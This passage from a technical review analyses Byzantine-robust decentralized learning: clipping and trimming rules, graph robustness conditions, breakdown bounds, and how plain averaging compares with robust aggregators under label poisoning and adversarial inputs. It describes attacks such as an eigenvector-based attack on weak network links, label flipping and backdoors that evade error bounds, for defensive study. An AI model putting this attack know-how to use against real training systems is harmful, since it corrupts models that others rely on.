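In the example with five values, the theory's clipping threshold is √6, or about 2.45, which gives a result of 2.89. But an agent can compute this threshold only if it already knows which neighbours are honest, and then it would not need to clip. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a rule of thumb that the theory does not cover.

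An advantage of clipping over trimming is that it can preserve the average of the honest models. Dezhboro and colleagues prove that it always does so if W is symmetric and all agents use the same τ. Clipping the messages between two agents then changes their updates by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel in the average. Take four agents, all linked, with values 0, 0, 0 and 4. With weights of 1/4 and τ = 1, the three agents at 0 move to 0.25 and the fourth moves to 3.25, so the sum is still 4 and all four eventually reach the true average of 1. Under W-MSR with f = 1, the agents at 0 discard the 4 in every round and never move, while the fourth agent moves toward 0, so all four end up at 0 and the fourth agent's information is lost.

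The removal rule from the opening example is a single step of iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which Zhaoxian Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Agent i starts with the set U of all the models it has received and its own. It computes the weighted average

a = Σ_{j in U} w_ij x_j / Σ_{j in U} w_ij,

removes the neighbour's model farthest from a, and repeats this with the smaller set until it has removed as many models as it could have Byzantine neighbours. It then adopts the weighted average of the rest. The agent must know that number in advance, and each removal costs another round of distances. Because IOS removes whole models, it does not produce mixtures like (0, 0, 0) above. Its weakness is that the false models are included in the average by which it judges them, so several attackers who send similar models can pull the average towards themselves and make an honest model look like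 the outlier.

Yang and Ghaderi's remove-then-clip (2024) combines the two approaches. As El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) explain in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, each agent first removes the neighbours' models farthest from its own and then clips the rest. Agents can compute the clipping threshold without knowing who is honest, unlike the threshold in He and colleagues' theory.

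### Why connectivity is not enough

Discarding messages amounts to cutting links, and which links are cut depends on the agents' values. Even a graph with many links can be split this way. Pirani and colleagues give the example of two equal groups in which every agent is linked to its whole group and to one partner in the other. With four agents in each group, every agent has four neighbours, and an attacker would have to remove four agents to disconnect the graph. Suppose f = 1 and one group holds the value 0 while the other holds 1. Each agent sees exactly one value that differs from its own, discards it and keeps its current value. The groups never agree, even without an attacker, however large they are.

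The missing property is r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two nonempty groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that group. The graph with two groups is only 1-robust, however large the groups are. Five agents who are all linked to each other form a 3-robust graph, because the smaller of any two such groups has at most two members, and each of those members has at least three neighbours outside the group.

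W-MSR brings all regular agents to agreement, within the range of their starting values, if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) explains this threshold with a lemma that an r-robust graph stays (r − k)-robust if each agent ignores up to k of its neighbours. W-MSR discards up to 2f values per agent, so a (2f + 1)-robust graph stays at least 1-robust. This means that in any two separate groups, at least one agent still uses a value from outside its own group, so the groups cannot both stay fixed at different values. For every f, W-MSR fails on some 2f-robust graphs, so no lower level of r-robustness is enough in general, although W-MSR can work on particular graphs that are less robust.

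A finer condition, (r, s)-robustness, also depends on how many agents link groups. For any two separate groups, it requires that every member of one group have at least r neighbours outside that group, or that at least s agents across both groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. With s = 1, this is ordinary r-robustness.

A network of six agents shows the difference between 2-robustness and (2, 2)-robustness. A1, A2 and A3 are all linked to one another, as are B1, B2 and B3. A1 is also linked to B1 and B2, and A2 to B3. This graph is 2-robust, but it isn't (2, 2)-robust because A1 is the only agent with two neighbours in the other group. Suppose the A agents start at 0, the B agents start at 1, and f = 1. If A1 is honest, it receives two 1s, discards one and uses the other to raise its own value, so the two groups begin to converge. If A1 is an attacker that keeps broadcasting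 0, every other agent receives at most one value from the other group and discards it, so no honest agent changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR withstands any f attackers that send the same value to all their neighbours if and only if the graph is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust.

High connectivity is enough if every agent knows the entire network. Pirani and colleagues cite a classical result that regular agents can always agree if the attackers number less than half the graph's connectivity and less than a third of all agents. However, this approach requires far more computation than W-MSR, which uses only local information but requires the graph to meet a stricter condition.

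### The breakdown point of a network

A rule's breakdown point is the amount of corruption beyond which it gives no guarantee. The median of a set of numbers has a breakdown point of one half. On a network, the breakdown point can be far lower and depends on the links between the regular agents. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) expresses it through an eigenvalue, which is much easier to compute than r-robustness on a large graph.

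Each link has a weight, for instance 1. The Laplacian matrix L has the total weight of each agent's links on its diagonal and the negative of each link's weight in the corresponding off-diagonal entry. A round of averaging is x(t+1) = x(t) − cLx(t), where the constant c sets how far the agents move, and the mixing matrix is W = I − cL. The smallest eigenvalue of L is 0. The second-smallest, μ_2, is positive only if the graph is connected, and a large μ_2 means that no sizeable group is poorly linked to the rest. Gaucher and colleagues compute μ_2 for the honest subgraph, which consists of the regular agents and the links between them. The quantity b is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any regular agent.

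They require very little of an algorithm. It must bring the regular agents' models strictly closer, on average, to the mean they started from. Even so, Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for all networks with given values of b and μ_2 unless

2b < μ_2.

The two groups with one-to-one links show why. With unit weights, their honest subgraph has μ_2 = 2, whatever the group size. If every agent also has one Byzantine neighbour, then b = 1 and 2b equals μ_2. Suppose one group holds 0, the other holds 1, and the Byzantine neighbours of the agents at 0 send −1. An agent at 0 then receives 0 from the rest of its group, one message of 1 and one of −1. It can't tell which of the last two came from its honest partner, so any move could take it away from the true average. No rule can help here, even though with fifty agents per group the local contamination rate is only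 1/52, or about 2%.

In a fully connected network with unit weights, μ_2 equals the number of regular agents. The condition then becomes the classical limit that fewer than one third of all agents may be Byzantine.

To get close to the bound, Gaucher and colleagues propose a clipping rule that they call CS+. Agent i updates its model to

x_i + c Σ_j w_ij Clip(x_j − x_i; τ_i),

where τ_i is the largest distance such that neighbours at least that far away have a combined weight of 2b or more. With unit weights, this is the 2b-th largest distance. In the opening example the neighbours' distances are 98, 2, 1 and 1, and b = 1, so the agent clips at 2. The agent needs to know b but not who is honest. At most half of the weight at or beyond the threshold can be Byzantine, so attackers cannot raise τ_i beyond the distance of the farthest honest neighbours.

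If c is at most one over the largest Laplacian eigenvalue of the honest subgraph, one round of CS+ multiplies the mean squared distance from the honest average by at most

1 − c(μ_2 − 4b).

The guarantee therefore holds when 4b < μ_2. The table below compares how many attackers the proofs cover when 100 regular agents are all linked to one another and to every attacker.

| Rule | Condition | Attackers covered |
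|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < μ_2 | 49 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ_2 | 24 |
| Discarding the farthest neighbours, up to weight b | 8b < μ_2 | 12 |
| IOS | 8b√100 ≤ μ_2 | 1 |

These are limits of the proofs, and a rule may survive more attackers in practice. On a fully linked network, the proof for CS+ covers attackers up to one fifth of all agents, while the limit is one third. Gaucher and colleagues show that clipping would reach the limit if the threshold were computed with knowledge of who is honest. Whether a rule without that knowledge can do so is an open question. Their limit also applies only to guarantees stated in terms of b and μ_2, and more attackers may be tolerable on some graphs.

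Sparse networks can satisfy the condition if their links are well spread. In a large random network where every regular agent has k regular neighbours, μ_2 is close to k − 2√(k − 1). With k = 11 it is about 4.7, which is enough for CS+ to withstand one Byzantine neighbour per agent, however many agents there are. A line of agents cannot satisfy the condition, because its μ_2 is at most 2.

The guarantee covers only a single round. Each round lets the attackers shift the honest average a little, and these shifts add up. After many rounds, the regular agents are sure to agree, but possibly on a model farther from the true average than their starting models were.

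Gaucher and colleagues also derived an attack from the same theory. It uses the eigenvector for μ_2 to find the two parts of the honest subgraph with the weakest links between them, then pushes their models in opposite directions. They tested it on handwritten digits, with a network whose honest subgraph had μ_2 = 16. The attack disrupted ClippedGossip, IOS and the discarding rule more than earlier attacks did, while CS+ withstood it well. They believe the attack worked because the task was fairly easy, which left the network's weak links as the main limit on robustness.

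### What remains guaranteed

The results so far concern only agreement, but in learning the agents also take gradient steps. Sundaram and Gharesifard combined trimming with shrinking step sizes for models with one parameter. On a (2f + 1)-robust graph, the regular agents then agree on a model that lies between the smallest and largest minimisers of their local losses, which is the convex hull of those minimisers. If the regular agents' losses have their minima at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the final model lies between 1 and 4 whatever the attackers send.

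If all regular agents have the same minimiser, the interval is a single point and they find the exact optimum. If their data differ, the guarantee only places their result somewhere in the interval, and no rule can remove this uncertainty entirely. Suppose a fifth agent behaves as if its data had mean 10. If it is honest, the optimum for all five agents is 4. If it is lying, the optimum for the other four is 2.5. Its messages are the same either way, so the other four reach the same model, which must be at least 0.75 from the optimum in at least one case. This example illustrates Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem that no method can be exactly optimal without attackers and also resist a single one.

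With several parameters, the hull of the minimisers may not even contain the honest optimum. Let one loss be ½(9u² + v²), with its minimum at (0, 0), and another ½((u − 1)² + 9(v − 1)²), with its minimum at (1, 1). Their sum has its minimum at (0.1, 0.9), which is not on the line between the two. For neural networks, researchers therefore bound the size of the gradient instead. Gaucher and colleagues combine CS+ with gradient steps that use momentum, a running average of past gradients that reduces noise. With enough rounds of averaging per gradient step, the mean squared gradient of the honest agents' loss falls to a floor of order

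θξ² / (γ(1 − θ)), with θ = 4b/μ_2.

Here ξ bounds the heterogeneity and γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph. More training doesn't lower this floor, which disappears only if there are no attackers or the honest agents' gradients are identical. Near the breakdown point, θ approaches 1, and the bound becomes useless before the condition 4b < μ_2 fails.

The loss falls mostly on agents with unusual data, because a rule that can ignore one dishonest agent can also ignore one honest agent whose patients differ from everyone else's. In the example with values 0, 0, 0 and 4, CS+ with b = 1 has the same effect as W-MSR, because the three agents at 0 set their clipping distance to zero. Ignoring honest agents in this way is one reason why robust aggregators can do worse than plain averaging when an attacker poisons only labels. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*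 (2026) instead presents a method for identifying the attackers statistically and cutting them off.

### Drawing new neighbours at random

All of these rules need a limit on the number of attackers around each agent. On a fixed graph, an attacker who can choose which agents to compromise may surround one victim. El Mrini and colleagues remove this advantage by giving every agent new neighbours in each round. After its gradient step, an agent picks s other agents at random, requests their models and combines them with its own using a robust aggregator. Because agents request models instead of accepting whatever arrives, attackers cannot flood the network with messages.

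The number of attackers an agent draws varies from round to round, but with high probability no regular agent draws more than b̂ in any round of training. El Mrini and colleagues call b̂/(s + 1) the effective adversarial fraction, and it must stay below one half. With 100 agents, ten of them attackers, and s = 15, an average draw contains about 1.5 attackers. But the 90 regular agents make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and the worst of these is likely to contain seven attackers. The effective fraction is then 7/16, or about 0.44, although the global contamination rate is only 0.10.

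The advantage of random draws is that s needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. In a simulation by El Mrini and colleagues with 100,000 agents, 10% of them attackers, s = 30 kept an honest majority in every draw over 200 rounds. A direct calculation gives about a 6% chance that at least one of the roughly 18 million draws has a malicious majority, so a cautious designer would choose a slightly larger s.

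They trained neural networks at a much smaller scale. Before applying the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, each agent replaced every model with the average of the models most similar to it. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed very high under three kinds of attack, both with the 100 agents above and in another network with six attackers among 30 agents. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 20 agents including three attackers reached nearly 75% accuracy with six draws per round, about the same as with all 19 other models. The method also did better than robust rules on fixed graphs with the same number of messages, especially when that number was small. It assumes that any two agents can exchange messages equally easily, which is often untrue for sensors with short-range radios and hospitals behind firewalls.

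### Protecting gradient tracking

Gradient tracking is harder to protect than diffusion, because attackers can falsify the gradient estimates as well as the models. Trimming also breaks the double stochasticity that the estimates rely on. Even with clipping at 0.5, Byzantine neighbours with a combined weight of 0.2 at every agent can shift the average estimate by 0.1 per round. The usual update does not remove this error, so it can reach 10 after 100 rounds.

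Dezhboro and colleagues combine clipping with random cuts in the network. Each agent clips both kinds of message around its own values. It also scores each link by the squared distance between the two agents' models, divided by the average of the models' squared lengths, plus the same ratio for their gradient estimates. Each ratio is at most 4, so the score S is at most 8. The agents use a link with probability

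1 if S ≤ S_0, and e^(−λ(S − S_0)) if S > S_0,

where S_0 is a tolerance and λ sets how sharply trust falls. When they drop a link, both agents add its weight to their own models, so W stays symmetric and doubly stochastic. A neighbour that sends exactly the negative of an agent's own model and estimate gets the maximum score of 8. With S_0 = 1 and λ = 1, the agents would use that link in only about one round in 1,100.

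An attacker whose messages stay within the tolerance keeps its link in every round, so only clipping limits the damage. For this case, Dezhboro and colleagues add a leak, which removes a fraction β of the accumulated error from each gradient estimate per round. With β = 0.1, the error in the example above cannot exceed 0.9. On handwritten digits, the version with the leak was the most accurate under all three attacks they tried. Its lead over the coordinate-wise trimmed mean reached 4.3 percentage points when the attackers kept their messages close to the honest ones.

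Their strongest theorem shows that the method matches the accuracy of training with a central server, up to small terms, but it requires the agents to cut every link to an attacker permanently. Their scoring rule never cuts a link permanently, since even the maximum score leaves a small positive probability of using it. When links to attackers remain in occasional use, they prove convergence only for the version with the leak, and only to within an error that grows with the clipping distance and the attackers' weight.

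## When plain averaging withstands poisoned labels better

Robust aggregators guard against agents that may send any message. An attacker who can only change labels is much weaker, because the poisoned agent still follows the algorithm and false labels can shift its gradient only by a limited amount under a loss such as softmax. Against such an attack, a robust rule may do more harm by discarding honest messages than good by discarding poisoned ones. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens.

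### Assumptions

The analysis covers diffusion, in which the agents combine models using either a robust aggregator or a weighted mean with a doubly stochastic mixing matrix W. The goal is to minimize f, the equally weighted average of the regular agents' losses, which excludes the poisoned agents' losses.

At every model x, each regular agent's gradient lies within a distance ξ of ∇f(x), and each poisoned agent's gradient lies within A of ∇f(x). The bound ξ is on the largest of the regular agents' distances, not their root mean square. Peng and colleagues measure the error by averaging the regular agents' models in each round, taking the squared length of ∇f at that average, and averaging the results over the rounds of a long run.

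### Why the network drops out of the averaging error

A doubly stochastic W leaves the plain average of all n models unchanged, so only the gradient steps move it. Suppose the models nearly agree on x and a fraction δ of the agents is poisoned. The average of all n gradients is then

(1 − δ) ∇f(x) + δ g̃ = ∇f(x) + δ (g̃ − ∇f(x)),

where g̃ is the average gradient of the poisoned agents. The second term has length at most δA. The average model stops moving when the whole expression is zero, and at that point ∇f(x) has length at most δA. The error is therefore of order δ²A², and the links between agents do not appear in it.

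A poorly connected network slows training because it leaves more disagreement among the agents. Peng and colleagues set the step size to 1/√K for a run of K rounds, so the contribution of this disagreement shrinks as 1/K. A long thin network needs many more rounds, but the bound on its final error is the same.

### What a robust rule can guarantee

A robust rule works on one neighbourhood at a time, so its error depends on the local contamination rate δ_max. Peng and colleagues call a rule robust if its output stays close to some weighted average of the regular inputs, within ρ times the largest distance of any regular input from that average. Gradient steps of size η push the regular models apart by about ηξ, so the rule can misplace an agent's model by about ρηξ in each round, which has the same effect as an error of ρξ in the gradient. For IOS, which repeatedly removes the model farthest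 from the weighted average, ρ is of order δ_max when δ_max is small, so the squared error is of order δ_max²ξ². For ClippedGossip, ρ is of order √δ_max, which gives a weaker bound of order δ_maxξ².

The matching lower bound covers majority-dominant rules. A rule is majority-dominant if it returns exactly z whenever more than half of an agent's inputs come from regular agents and are all the same vector z. The trimmed mean and FABA, the server-based forerunner of IOS, are majority-dominant. IOS is too if the poisoned inputs carry less than half the weight. Clipping rules are not, because with any threshold above zero, a message that differs from z still moves the agent a little.

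The proof compares two situations in which any such rule gives the same result. Four regular agents are all linked to one another, and each also has two of four poisoned agents as neighbours. In the first situation, the regular agents hold data with label 1 and the poisoned agents hold data with label 2. In the second, two of the regular agents hold genuine data with label 2 and all other agents hold data with label 1. In both situations, a regular agent combines four models trained on label 1 with two trained on label 2. The inputs to each poisoned agent also match across the two situations. Majority dominance requires every agent to follow label 1 in the first situation, so every agent must also follow it in the second, which means ignoring half of the regular agents. In general, the error can be at least δ_max²c²/8, where c is the smaller of A and ξ.

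Peng and colleagues do not discuss a weakness of this construction. When all regular agents are linked to one another, each neighbourhood contains every regular agent and at most all of the poisoned ones, so δ_max cannot exceed δ. In the eight-agent network, δ_max is 1/3 and δ is 1/2. Plain averaging does just as badly there in its worst case, since it gives label 2 half the weight in the first situation, where label 2 should have none. The claim that averaging does better when δ is below δ_max therefore rests on comparing rates proved on different networks and needs support from examples and experiments.

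### When poisoned gradients are no stranger than honest ones

If all regular agents have similar data, ξ is close to zero while A is not, and a robust rule should easily outperform averaging. Averaging can do as well only if regular gradients differ about as much as poisoned ones. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that regular gradients do differ this much in softmax regression when each regular agent holds data from a different class.

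Let ā be an agent's average input, and assume it has no negative entries, as with pixel values. With K classes, the agent's gradient has norm at most √K ‖ā‖, whatever labels the agent holds. Any two gradients therefore differ by at most 2√K times the largest ‖ā‖ among the agents, and this is an upper bound on both A and ξ.

We can bound ξ from below by setting all model parameters to zero, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. The agent that holds class k then has the gradient −(1 − 1/K)ā with respect to the parameters of class k. For every other regular agent, this gradient has the opposite sign, because the agent has only samples from other classes. With h regular agents, the gradient of the agent that holds class k is therefore at least (1 − 1/h)(1 − 1/K)‖ā‖ away from the global gradient.

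For ten classes and nine regular agents, this makes ξ at least 0.8 times the largest ‖ā‖ among the regular agents, while A is at most 6.3 times the largest at any agent. If inputs are of similar size at all agents, A is at most about eight times ξ, so "the same order" could mean a factor of more than 60 in the squared error. But when Peng and colleagues measured both quantities during training on fully separated classes, ξ came close to A. A poisoned agent whose images of 2 are labeled 7 is about as unusual as an honest agent that is the only one with any 7s.

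### The two contamination rates on ten agents

With A and ξ of the same order, the comparison reduces to δ² versus δ_max². The main 2026 experiments use ten agents, one of them poisoned, so δ is 1/10 on every graph. In the dense two-castle graph, the smallest neighbourhood that includes the poisoned agent has nine members. In the fan graph, nine regular agents form a line and the poisoned agent is a hub linked to all of them. The neighbourhood of an agent at either end of the line contains only that agent, the next agent in the line and the hub.

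| Graph | δ | δ_max | δ² | δ_max² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 1/10 | 1/9 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| Fan | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 11.1 |

These ratios ignore constants, which are large. The proven upper bound on the error of averaging is 4δ²A², or 0.04A² here. For majority-dominant rules at δ_max = 1/3, the lower bound is 0.014ξ² if A is at least ξ. So even a factor of eleven is not enough to prove which rule has the smaller error.

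The upper bound for robust rules does not apply to the fan, because it requires every regular agent's neighbourhood to carry more than half of the regular agents' total influence weight. An agent inside the line has only three of the nine regular agents in its neighbourhood. Peng and colleagues take this to suggest that robust rules may fail on sparse networks. The evidence is weak, because the same condition fails on a line of nine honest agents with no attacker, where averaging certainly works.

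A small calculation gives better evidence. Each agent has the loss ½(x − m)², where m is 1 for the regular agents at positions 2, 5 and 8 of the line and 0 for the other six regular agents. The optimum for the regular agents is 1/3. The poisoned agent's m can be 0 or 1. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest value in each neighbourhood. The table gives the common model as the step size tends to zero.

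| Poisoned agent's m | Averaging, either network | Trimmed mean, all agents linked | Trimmed mean, fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.508 |

When all agents are linked, averaging and trimming do about equally well. Averaging is closer to 1/3 when the poisoned m is 0, and trimming is closer when it is 1. On the fan, averaging gives the same result as when all agents are linked, and it is closer to 1/3 than trimming in both cases. Trimming does worse there because every regular neighbourhood contains exactly one honest agent with m = 1. If the hub holds 0, that agent always has the highest value, so all its regular neighbours discard it. The value can then spread only through the hub, which receives values from all three such agents and discards just one.

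### Experiments on three graphs

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on the MNIST digits and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR100, which has photographs of 100 classes. The poisoned agent reversed the order of its labels, so a digit b became 9 − b. They divided the data among the agents at random, mildly unevenly, or so that no two agents shared a class. They used the two-castle graph, the fan, and a line of ten agents in which the poisoned agent separates the regular agents into two groups. The averaging agents used Metropolis weights.

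Among the robust rules compared, RFA approximates the point with the smallest total distance to all the models. LFighter sorts gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

| Graph | Same mix of classes | Mildly uneven | Fully different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | Averaging among the best |
| Line | All rules close to training without an attack | All rules lose accuracy | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter drop sharply |
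| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS beat averaging | Robust rules begin to lose accuracy | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

The pattern fits the theory, including the cases where robust rules perform better. On the line network, robust rules do no harm when agents have similar data, because an agent cut off from half the network can still learn every class from its own data. When agents hold different classes, an agent cut off this way gets no information about some of them.

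On the two-castle graph, averaging has a small advantage at best, as the ratio of 1.2 between the rates would suggest. Peng and colleagues also trained a larger neural network on this graph with Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Averaging did worse than the robust rules when the agents' data were similar or mildly uneven, and came second to RFA when the data were fully different. It stayed among the top three when they raised the number of poisoned agents to three or the total number of agents to thirty.

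The two clipping rules are not among those listed as dropping sharply on the line and the fan. This makes sense because a clipped message still carries part of what an unusual agent has learned, so knowledge of a rare class can still spread, though more slowly.

### How honest but rare data disappear

The 2024 analysis reached the central result for learning with a server. The server receives messages from every participant, so there is only one contamination rate, δ, and averaging again has an error of order δ²A². Peng and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this order when A and ξ are comparable, provided its result does not depend on knowing which participants are poisoned. The trimmed mean and FABA reach the same order for small δ, but the bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2, and the bound for FABA does so as δ approaches 1/3. The later work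 added the network, which creates the difference between the contamination rates.

The server experiments also had ten participants, one of them poisoned. They show most clearly how discarding messages can reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues divided MNIST among the participants with a parameter β, where a small β means that each participant holds few classes, and varied the share of labels that the poisoned participant flipped. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network in per cent.

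| β | Labels flipped | Averaging | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

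At β = 0.01, the trimmed mean is 14.5 points behind averaging even when nobody has flipped any label, so the attack cannot be the reason. If one participant holds nearly all the images of a digit, only that participant pushes the digit's parameters up while the others push them down, and trimming removes its value as an outlier. FABA may discard the participant's whole message. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, traces the problem to the assumption, shared by all such distance-based rules, that honest participants have similar data.

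Averaging is often not the best choice on uneven data, though. With all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat it by about 11 points at β = 0.1, and LFighter still does at β = 0.03. Averaging beats every rule against a full attack only when the data are very uneven. A stronger attack can also be easier to filter out. At β = 0.05, FABA reached 85.7% with 60% of the labels flipped and 93.9% with 80% flipped, presumably because the poisoned participant then stood out more than the honest ones. Jumps this large between neighbouring settings need repeated runs, but the published table gives only one number for each setting.

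Robust rules differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when there is no attack. In the server-based experiments of *Fed-Credit* (2024), on unevenly divided MNIST data with no attackers, Krum reached 85.3% and plain averaging about 96%. Krum selects the single message closest to its nearest neighbours, so it ignores most participants in every round. The trimmed mean and the median did about as well as averaging here, so the data were probably divided less unevenly than in the β = 0.01 case.

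One remedy is to make the messages more alike before applying the robust rule. El Mrini and colleagues did this by having each agent first replace every model with an average of similar ones. Bucketing, which averages random groups of messages, has the same purpose. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), these steps improve accuracy on uneven data but take more computation and can lower the breakdown point. With bucketing, for example, if two of ten messages are false and the server averages the messages in pairs, up to two of the five averages are false, so the contaminated share can rise from 20% to 40%.

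### Where the result stops

Plain averaging's advantage depends on A being finite and not much larger than ξ. Byzantine agents have no such bound, and a single one that keeps repeating one number can still take over a network that averages. Scaling up poisoned updates, as the attackers did in the backdoor experiments of Syros and colleagues, also raises A. Label poisoning alone can break the bound too if the loss is squared error and the labels are unbounded numbers. Peng and colleagues point out that other researchers have proved certain robust aggregators optimal for attacks that can cause unbounded disturbance. Anyone who chooses plain averaging therefore has to be confident that an attacker can change only the labels.

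The independence from topology also requires a doubly stochastic W. If the agents on the fan took plain means of their neighbourhoods, the poisoned hub would have an influence weight of 10/44, or about 0.23, instead of 0.10. The regular agents would also have unequal weights, which would shift the result even without an attack.

The 2026 theorems assume every agent computes its full gradient in every round. The ResNet18 experiments instead used batches of 32 images and gave similar rankings. Peng and colleagues leave a tight bound for noisy gradients on networks to future work. Their 2024 analysis covers noisy gradients when there is a server, using momentum to reduce the noise.

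A small error in this sense does not rule out a backdoor either. An attacker can change a parameter that responds only to the trigger without changing ∇f, so the bound of order δ²A² can hold even when the backdoor works every time.

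## Perturbed inputs and adversarial training across the network

Unlike poisoned data or a false message, an adversarial example usually reaches a model after training. It does not change the model's parameters by itself, so it is not obvious that the network of agents matters.

### When a perturbed input spreads

If the models are fixed, a perturbed input affects only the agent that receives it. Suppose the three hospitals have finished training and someone alters a scan in Zurich. Zurich's model misreads the scan, but the models in Dresden and Cambridge are unaffected because they don't receive it and no longer exchange parameters with Zurich.

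The effect can spread if the agents combine their predictions. Suppose three agents photograph the same object and each gives the correct class a score of 2. A negative score means an error. If altering one photograph lowers its score by 5, the average is 1/3 and the joint answer is still correct. If the score falls by 7, the average is −1/3 and the joint answer is wrong. A majority vote would be right in both cases, because two of the three agents saw unaltered photographs.

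Harm from a perturbed input can also spread through the network if the agents keep learning from the inputs they receive. The harm then depends mostly on the label. If an agent uses its own wrong prediction as the label, it poisons its own training data, and averaging passes the error to other agents. If the label is correct, for example because a radiologist later supplies the true diagnosis for an altered scan, the agent gains an example that the model found hard, and learning from it may even help. Adversarial training applies this idea by having agents deliberately perturb their training inputs to raise the loss as much as the bound ε on the perturbation allows.

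Adversarial training differs from an attack in the size of the perturbation, ε. In the placement experiments of Piaseczny and colleagues, the compromised agents used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a common tool for such training, but their perturbations were far larger than those used in training.

### One perturbation and many similar models

Consensus creates another risk, even when the models are fixed. The agents end up with nearly the same model, so an input that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. To design such an input, an attacker needs only one agent's model, and every participant has one.

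For a linear classifier this is easy to quantify. Let a be the features, y = ±1 the label and x_i the model of agent i, which predicts the sign of x_i·a. The margin y x_i·a is positive when the prediction is correct. The most damaging perturbation of length ε against agent 1 is

v = −ε y x_1/‖x_1‖,

which lowers agent 1's margin by ε‖x_1‖. If agent i's model differs from x_1 by at most 5% of the length of x_1, the same v lowers agent i's margin by at least 95% as much. Small step sizes and gradient tracking bring the models closer together, so they also make one perturbation work on more agents.

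For other losses, a small perturbation v with norm at most ε changes the loss by about v·∇_a ℓ, where ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the input. If the loss is smooth, this gradient differs between agents i and 1 by at most a constant L times the distance between their models, so the effects of v on their losses differ by at most about εL‖x_i − x_1‖. In a neural network L may be large, so the attack may not transfer even between nearby models.

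*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim and Madaan, 2022) studied this kind of transfer among clients that share a server. A dishonest client designs inputs to fool the others' models, for instance to get past their spam filters. Adversarial training gave only limited protection. Combining it with personalised learning, which lets each client's model differ from the common one, raised robustness to these attacks by 60% compared with federated adversarial training.

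That fits the argument about similar models. For example, the classifiers (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both accurate on data where either feature is enough to identify the class, but the worst perturbation against one has no effect on the other. The drawback is that agents with such different models learn less from each other. The 60% figure is relative and does not give the share of attacks that transfer. It is still an open question how often a perturbation designed for one agent fools another on a sparse graph, and the experiments on adversarial training over graphs do not measure this.

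### A worst-case loss for every agent

Cao and colleagues formulate adversarial training on a graph as a min-max problem. Agent k chooses a bound ε_k and a norm for measuring perturbations. Write ℓ(x; a, y) for the loss of model x on an example with features a and label y. The agent's robust loss F_k(x) is the average, over its examples, of

max ℓ(x; a + v, y) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε_k.

The agents then look for the x that minimises π_1 F_1(x) + … + π_n F_n(x), where π_k is agent k's influence weight. The label stays correct. Each agent computes the perturbations itself to prepare for later attacks, so nobody has to attack the training data.

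The choice of norm affects how large a perturbation a given bound allows. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, so bounding it limits the total change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if their values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 0.3. Such a perturbation has a length of 0.3 · √784 = 8.4, several times the ℓ2 bounds that Cao and colleagues use for the same images.

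Different bounds make sense when agents face different risks. A hospital that receives scans from outside contractors may want a larger ε_k than one that produces all its own scans. But the hospitals train a common model, so each hospital's choice affects the others. For small ε_k in the ℓ2 norm, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε_k‖∇_a ℓ‖. If the agents' data are similar, the network therefore trains roughly as if every agent had the bound π_1ε_1 + … + π_nε_n, where π_k is agent k's influence weight.

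### Finding the worst perturbation

Logistic regression has an exact solution. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y x·a is the margin. The loss falls as m rises, so the worst v is the one that makes y x·(a + v) as small as possible. This equals m + y x·v. The dot product of x with a vector of length ε is never below −ε‖x‖, and it reaches this value when the vector points directly against x. For the ℓ2 norm, the worst perturbation is therefore

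v* = −ε y x/‖x‖,

and the robust loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖x‖)).

With an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The worst perturbation changes each feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. It is v* = −ε y sign(x), where x is the parameter vector and the sign is applied to each entry, and it lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the parameters' absolute values.

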